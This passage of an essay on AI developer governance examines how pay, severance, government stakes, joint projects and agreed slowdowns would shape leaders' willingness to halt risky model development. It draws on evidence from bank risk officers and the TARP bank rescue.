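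The company would have to set terms before a halt for compensating staff, because afterward nobody could easily separate the fall in share value caused by the halt from the fall caused by the accident that prompted it. A fixed payment would be better than a promise to cover every loss, because that promise would also insure staff against the results of their own carelessness.

Reassignment is cheaper than compensation, and software companies often move people between teams. Much of the work, such as running servers, would hardly change. OpenAI did something similar in August when it moved safety and alignment work to its new secure systems first, so that this work could resume before other research. Because safety research overlaps with research on more powerful models, a team could carry on much of its old work under a new name, so someone outside the team would have to check.

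### Evidence from bank risk officers

Banks have long employed chief risk officers, executives who track the bank's risks and can object to loans and trades. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tested whether strong, independent risk officers made American banks safer in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). An early version of the paper covered 74 large, listed bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks.

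They gave each bank a yearly score based on its public filings. The score was higher if the chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among the bank's five best-paid people and was paid more relative to the chief executive. It was also higher if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with banking experience. Their main measure of risk was the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days, about 13 days a year.

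Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had smaller extreme losses during it. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with smaller extreme losses and a higher return on assets the next year.

A cautious board may both hire a strong risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the officer may not be the reason the bank avoids them. Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for lasting differences between banks, which partly addresses this problem, but a bank that became more cautious could have changed both its risk officer and its lending at the same time. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) similarly found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive.

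Rank and pay offer little protection if the chief executive can dismiss the risk officer. In 2004 the British bank HBOS dismissed Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, who said he had warned that its sales culture was out of control. The bank denied that this was the reason, and a review by the accounting firm KPMG supported the bank's account. HBOS needed a rescue in 2008.

The evidence from banks applies only partly to AI developers. Reckless lending eventually hurts a bank's own shareholders, so a good risk officer protects them. At an AI developer, most of the harm from a serious accident could fall on outsiders, so a risk officer who worked only for shareholders would have less reason to object.

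Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest equivalent, which is why the company scored 75% for such a role in the study by Stelling and colleagues. But Anthropic has given the job to two of its founders, first Sam McCandlish and then, in October 2024, Kaplan. Either would lose about $2 billion if a halt cut the share price by 10%. A founder has the rank to stop a model, but a hired officer on a fixed salary would have less to lose by doing so. OpenAI's committee could hire such an officer and have the Foundation pay her, so that the company's executives could not dismiss her.

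## Government stakes, joint projects and limits on pay

A safety committee can stop one company's model, but rivals can carry on with theirs. Governance changes from outside the company could bind several developers at once. A government could take a stake in a company or take it over. Two developers could merge to stop racing each other, or all developers could agree to slow down.

### Whose agreement each change needs

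| Change | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The government receives 5% of the shares | The company's board, plus the OpenAI Foundation if the shares are a new class that votes on directors | The board |
| The government buys the company, or a rival merges with it | The board, the Foundation in writing and a majority of the shareholders' votes, after 21 days' notice to California's attorney general | The board, most of whose directors the trust elects, and four of the seven founders |
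| Congress takes the company over by law | Nobody | Nobody |
| Rivals agree to slow down | Management or the board | Management or the board |

A government could not gain control of OpenAI or Anthropic just by buying out their investors, because the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would still choose most of Anthropic's.

Congress could override these arrangements, but the Constitution would require it to pay the owners, normally the market value of what it took. A president could not easily do this alone. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to head off a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Market value would compensate a founder for his shares but not for the private benefits of control, so he would still have reason to fight the law.

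Officials can also control what a company does without owning any of it. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to comply with a federal export-control directive. Avcioglu (2026) reports that the company could restore access only after addressing officials' safety concerns. No shares changed hands, and the usual definition of a change of control would not have covered the order.

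### The proposal for a 5% stake

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's latest valuation. According to Avcioglu, Sam Altman suggested that other leading developers give stakes of the same size to a government fund, and argued that this was the best way to share the gains from AI with the public. Those developers could include Anthropic, Google and Meta, but it was unclear whether they would agree. The proposal came up in early talks, and no company has announced a binding agreement.

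If OpenAI issued the new shares for free, every existing shareholder's holding would shrink by 5%. Greg Brockman would lose about $1.5 billion and the Foundation about $9 billion. If Anthropic did the same, Dario Amodei would lose about $1 billion. Altman had no shares when OpenAI restructured, so he may have proposed a gift that would cost him nothing directly. The other shareholders would gain only if the government's stake raised the company's value by more than 5.3%, perhaps because the government regulated the company more favorably or bought more from it.

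People worried about safety would not want a friendlier regulator. The government's direct financial conflict of interest is small, since a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $4.3 billion, and annual federal spending is about $7 trillion. The political conflict could be larger if officials claimed credit for the fund's gains.

A government stake also does not necessarily weaken a company's leaders. The US government acquired 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion. Intel announced that the government would take no board seat and would vote as the board recommended, with limited exceptions. On those terms, a 5% stake would give management a reliable block of votes, and a leader who feared dismissal or a takeover might welcome it.

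### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles separate from the company's legal charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI says this is meant to avoid a late race that leaves too little time for safety. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

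The promise gained some official standing in the October 2025 restructuring, when the attorneys general made the new operating company adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this a key concession. However, *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left out the promise, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The attorneys general can still ask about the Charter, since senior executives must be available to meet them at least quarterly.

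Even sincere leaders could avoid keeping this promise, because OpenAI's leaders would themselves decide whether a rival was close, whether it was ahead and whether it shared their values. They would lose most of their power if they answered yes. Several AI companies exist because their founders did not trust the people already building the technology. A binding version would need an outside body to decide when the conditions were met, and a list of what OpenAI would hand over, such as computing power, staff or model weights.

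OpenAI might be able to assist the other project without merging with it. It could license its models to the project without a shareholder vote, though the Foundation would have to approve the sale of a material part of the company's assets. A full merger would need every party in the table to agree, and antitrust regulators could still challenge it.

### An agreed slowdown

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why developers who all want to slow down may still race. Suppose a leader owns 2% of a $50 billion company. If she pauses alone, customers move to rivals and the company loses 10% of its value, which costs her $100 million. If every developer pauses, she might lose only 3%, or $30 million, and the pause would do more good. But if her company kept going while the others paused, it might gain 10%. Each leader is therefore better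 off if all pause than if none does, and better off still if she alone keeps going, so an agreement to pause is unlikely to last without checks.

On July 28, 2026, staff of the leading developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gave an early total of 1,224 signatories.

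About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind, according to a count that Mowshowitz quotes. The percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. No notable signatures came from xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Christopher Olah were among the signatories. They are a majority of the founders who control Anthropic's Class F share, so they could block a merger there, and they have publicly said they want the option of a slowdown. The letter does not commit any of them to anything. Signing required little of staff, so the letter is better evidence that they fear a race than that they would accept a loss to end one.

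In September Amodei published an essay that urged developers to improve their most advanced models more slowly. One step of its three-step plan was to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, but the Indian Express quotes him as saying that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also commit to independent evaluators with such access. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

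Evaluator access was the most concrete promise in these replies, and outsiders can check whether a company keeps it. If a developer wrote the promise into its published safety framework, California could fine it under SB 53 for breaking that promise. Outsiders have no comparable way to check a general intention to go more slowly. The leaders also still control what they promised, and any of them could later say that a rival broke the understanding first.

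Antitrust law is another obstacle because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Geoff Penington, who works at OpenAI, signed the letter but warned of antitrust problems. A law that set the same pace for every company would avoid those problems and also bind companies whose leaders had made no promises. Amodei had already moved in that direction in June, when he published an earlier essay alongside Anthropic's proposal for legislation on testing frontier models.

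### Limits on pay in the bank rescue

The American banking crisis provides the closest evidence on how leaders respond when the state attaches conditions to their pay. In October 2008 Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which let the Treasury invest in banks. The Treasury mostly bought preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and normally carries no vote. By the end of 2009, 707 institutions had taken a total of $205 billion through the main program (Calomiris and Khan, 2015, *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*).

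The first rules restricted golden parachutes. Barclay Damon's *Executive Compensation Standards Required of Financial Institutions* (2008) explains that these were payments of at least three times an executive's average annual pay, made because of dismissal or the company's failure. In February 2009 Congress also limited bonuses for the top earners to a third of their total pay. At the seven companies that received exceptional help, a Treasury official known as the special master generally limited cash pay to $500,000. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *Executive Compensation Restrictions in the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2011) reports that total pay for each company's 25 highest earners fell by an average of 54.8% in a year.

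Brian Cadman, Mary Ellen Carter and Luann Lynch (2012) studied 263 listed banks that the government had approved for the money. Hayward (2012) reports that 35 of them, or 13%, turned it down, and that banks with higher-paid chief executives were more likely to refuse. According to Calomiris and Khan, banks at the 75th percentile of pay were twice as unwilling to accept as those at the 25th. Banks whose executives had severance agreements also hesitated more.

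Bayazitova and Shivdasani (2012), in *Assessing TARP*, likewise found that worries about executive pay led banks to reject TARP money or leave the program. Wilson and Wu (2012), in *Escaping TARP*, found that banks that had paid their chief executives highly in 2008 were significantly more likely to repay early, in 2009. By the end of that year, banks had bought back $70.7 billion of the $204.6 billion of stock they had sold to the government, about 35%.

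All three papers compare banks that made different choices, but the banks did not choose at random. Large, healthy banks tend to pay more and need rescuing less. Wilson and Wu found that the banks that left early were also larger, with stronger capital and fewer bad loans, and Bayazitova and Shivdasani found that strong banks opted out. Some of the apparent effect of pay may therefore be due to the banks' health. Still, all three papers found effects in the same direction, and bankers complained publicly that the pay rules were onerous.

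The refusals seem to have done little harm. Banks that turned the money down later lent as much as those that took it and had equally strong capital. Carter and her co-authors suggest that the pay limits may usefully have kept out banks that did not need help. A safety measure could not work that way, because the most successful developers would have the most reason to refuse and would also be the ones it most needed to include.

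The Treasury wanted the healthiest banks to join. Calomiris and Khan report that large banks that did not need help objected to any limit on dividends, so the government let them keep paying dividends, apparently to win their consent. Calomiris and Khan think this was a bad deal, because investors could already tell that JPMorgan Chase was healthier than Citigroup, and JPMorgan's participation did nothing to make Citigroup look stronger.

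### Avoiding the government's directors

Bank leaders tried to protect their pay, and they also seem to have tried to keep government appointees off their boards. If a bank missed six quarterly dividends, the Treasury could appoint up to two directors to its board. Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues (2021), in *The Carrot and the Stick*, counted how many dividends each bank had missed in each quarter. Cases with five missed dividends were only 3.4% rarer than cases with four, but cases with six were 24% rarer than cases with five. Banks seem to have found the money to pay when missing one more dividend would have let the Treasury appoint directors.

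This is good evidence that leaders will work to keep government directors off their boards, since the sixth payment was no harder to make than the fifth. The Treasury appointed directors at only 16 of the 162 banks that became eligible. Those 16 banks then became more profitable than similar ones, and the pay of chief executives with poor results fell.

Mücke and colleagues also found that eligible banks left the program faster after Citigroup's board forced out its chief executive, Vikram Pandit, in October 2012. This is weaker evidence about state control, because the Treasury had sold its last Citigroup common stock nearly two years earlier and the directors who removed him were not its appointees under the six-dividend rule.

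Findings are mixed on whether bankers lost their jobs because their banks accepted the money. Cadman and his co-authors found higher executive turnover at banks that took it. ESCP's *Bank risk after bailouts* describes a study of all 453 listed banks, in which chief executives of the 211 that took the money were more likely to keep their jobs during the crisis. Both results could be true if the executives who left ranked below the chief executive.

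Limits on annual pay would hardly matter to a founder. By the latest reports, Musk and Altman each draw less than $100,000 a year, far below the special master's $500,000 limit. The rules would affect hired executives such as Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, whose awards in February 2026 were worth about $228 million at the offering price, and researchers whom rivals could hire. Many banks also needed the government's money, but OpenAI can raise enormous sums from private investors. A government that wanted a developer's consent would have to offer something investors could not, such as permits, contracts or protection from a rival that refused to slow down.

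### Severance when the state takes over

A company could promise its leaders severance if control passed to a government. Ordinary contracts cover a purchase of shares but may not cover a takeover by statute or a transfer of the models to a joint project, so the contract would have to name those events. Rao's unvested options already vest early if he loses his job around a change of control, and the wider wording would protect roughly $405 million for him. Dario Amodei's existing severance, about $50 million with early vesting, is due after any dismissal without cause.

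The payment would reward hired executives most, and it could remove their reason to advise against a transfer. It would not influence a founder with $20 billion. Altman is the hardest case to judge. If he still has no shares, a payment would be his only direct gain from a transfer, but he has over $2 billion in other investments and says the job interests him more than money.

Leaders also have reason to doubt that they would receive the severance. After the government took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008, their regulator barred them from paying severance to the two departing chief executives. A law transferring an AI company would have to state expressly that the severance contracts will be honored. The bank studies suggest that this protection matters, since banks with severance agreements were more hesitant to accept rules that cancelled them. The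 studies do not show that adding new severance secures consent.

Severance would be hardest to defend if a takeover followed an accident, because the leaders would collect money for the failure that caused it. A contract could deny severance to anyone who hid a test result or overrode a safety objection, but that term has to be in place beforehand. Congress told the special master to seek refunds of bank bonuses paid before February 2009 but gave him no power to demand them. He called $1.7 billion of payments "disfavored" and recovered none of it, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel.

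### Shares in a joint project

Rivals could instead exchange their shares for shares in a single project. Suppose two developers are each worth $1 trillion, and that the winner of their race will be worth $1.8 trillion and the loser $200 billion. A leader who owns 2% of one company will have $36 billion if it wins and $4 billion if it loses, so a rushed release that raises its chance of winning by five percentage points is worth $1.6 billion to her. If she swaps her shares for 1% of the combined company, she has $20 billion either way and no longer gains that $1.6 billion by rushing.

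The exchange costs shareholders nothing if the project develops AI at the same speed, but if it goes more slowly, someone has to bear the loss. OpenAI and Anthropic together were worth roughly $2.25 trillion at their March and November 2026 valuations. Compensating their shareholders for a 10% fall in value would take $225 billion, more than the Treasury put into all 707 banks.

The exchange rewards people in proportion to what they own, so those who profited most from the race would get the largest stakes. They would also still have an incentive to make the project grow. Preferred stock would reduce that incentive, because someone holding $20 billion of it at the banks' 5% rate would receive $1 billion a year however fast the project moved. But neither kind of share compensates a leader for losing power, and a joint project needs only one chief executive. A leader without equity would have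 nothing to exchange and would probably bargain for that job.

### Steady pay during a pause

A company could also guarantee that pay does not fall when it pauses work. Protecting Rao's February awards against a 10% fall in the share price would cost at least $23 million. Doing the same for the shares that Anthropic's seven founders own would cost about $14 billion, which would be hard for a board to justify. The guarantee therefore suits hired managers and staff, and a leader may not be willing to pause if they would leave.

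The company should pay the guarantee in cash. The Congressional Oversight Panel warned that stock granted by a distressed company rewards risk, because its low price can rise much further than it can fall. New shares granted during a pause would also reward risk, and would give staff a reason to press for an early restart. The guarantee should exclude anyone whose carelessness caused the pause.

### Paying people who built the risk

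All of these payments would go to people who chose to build a dangerous technology, and many voters would find that offensive. Calomiris and Khan say the real costs of the bank rescue include its perceived unfairness and the encouragement it gave banks to take risks in future, though both are hard to measure. That encouragement could be a bigger problem in AI. If investors knew that governments would buy out any developer that became dangerous enough, they would have one more reason to fund new ones.

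A fixed cutoff date would help by limiting the buyout offer to companies already at the frontier when it appeared. Taking control along with the shares would also help, since the bank evidence suggests that leaders work hard to keep governments off their boards, and few would seek a buyout that ended their power.

Whether the payments are worth making depends on how much they change the odds of an accident. If an accident would do $3 trillion of damage, a $1 billion payment breaks even by lowering the chance of one by a thirtieth of a percentage point. That benefit is cancelled if the prospect of similar payments attracts one more developer and raises the chance by the same amount.
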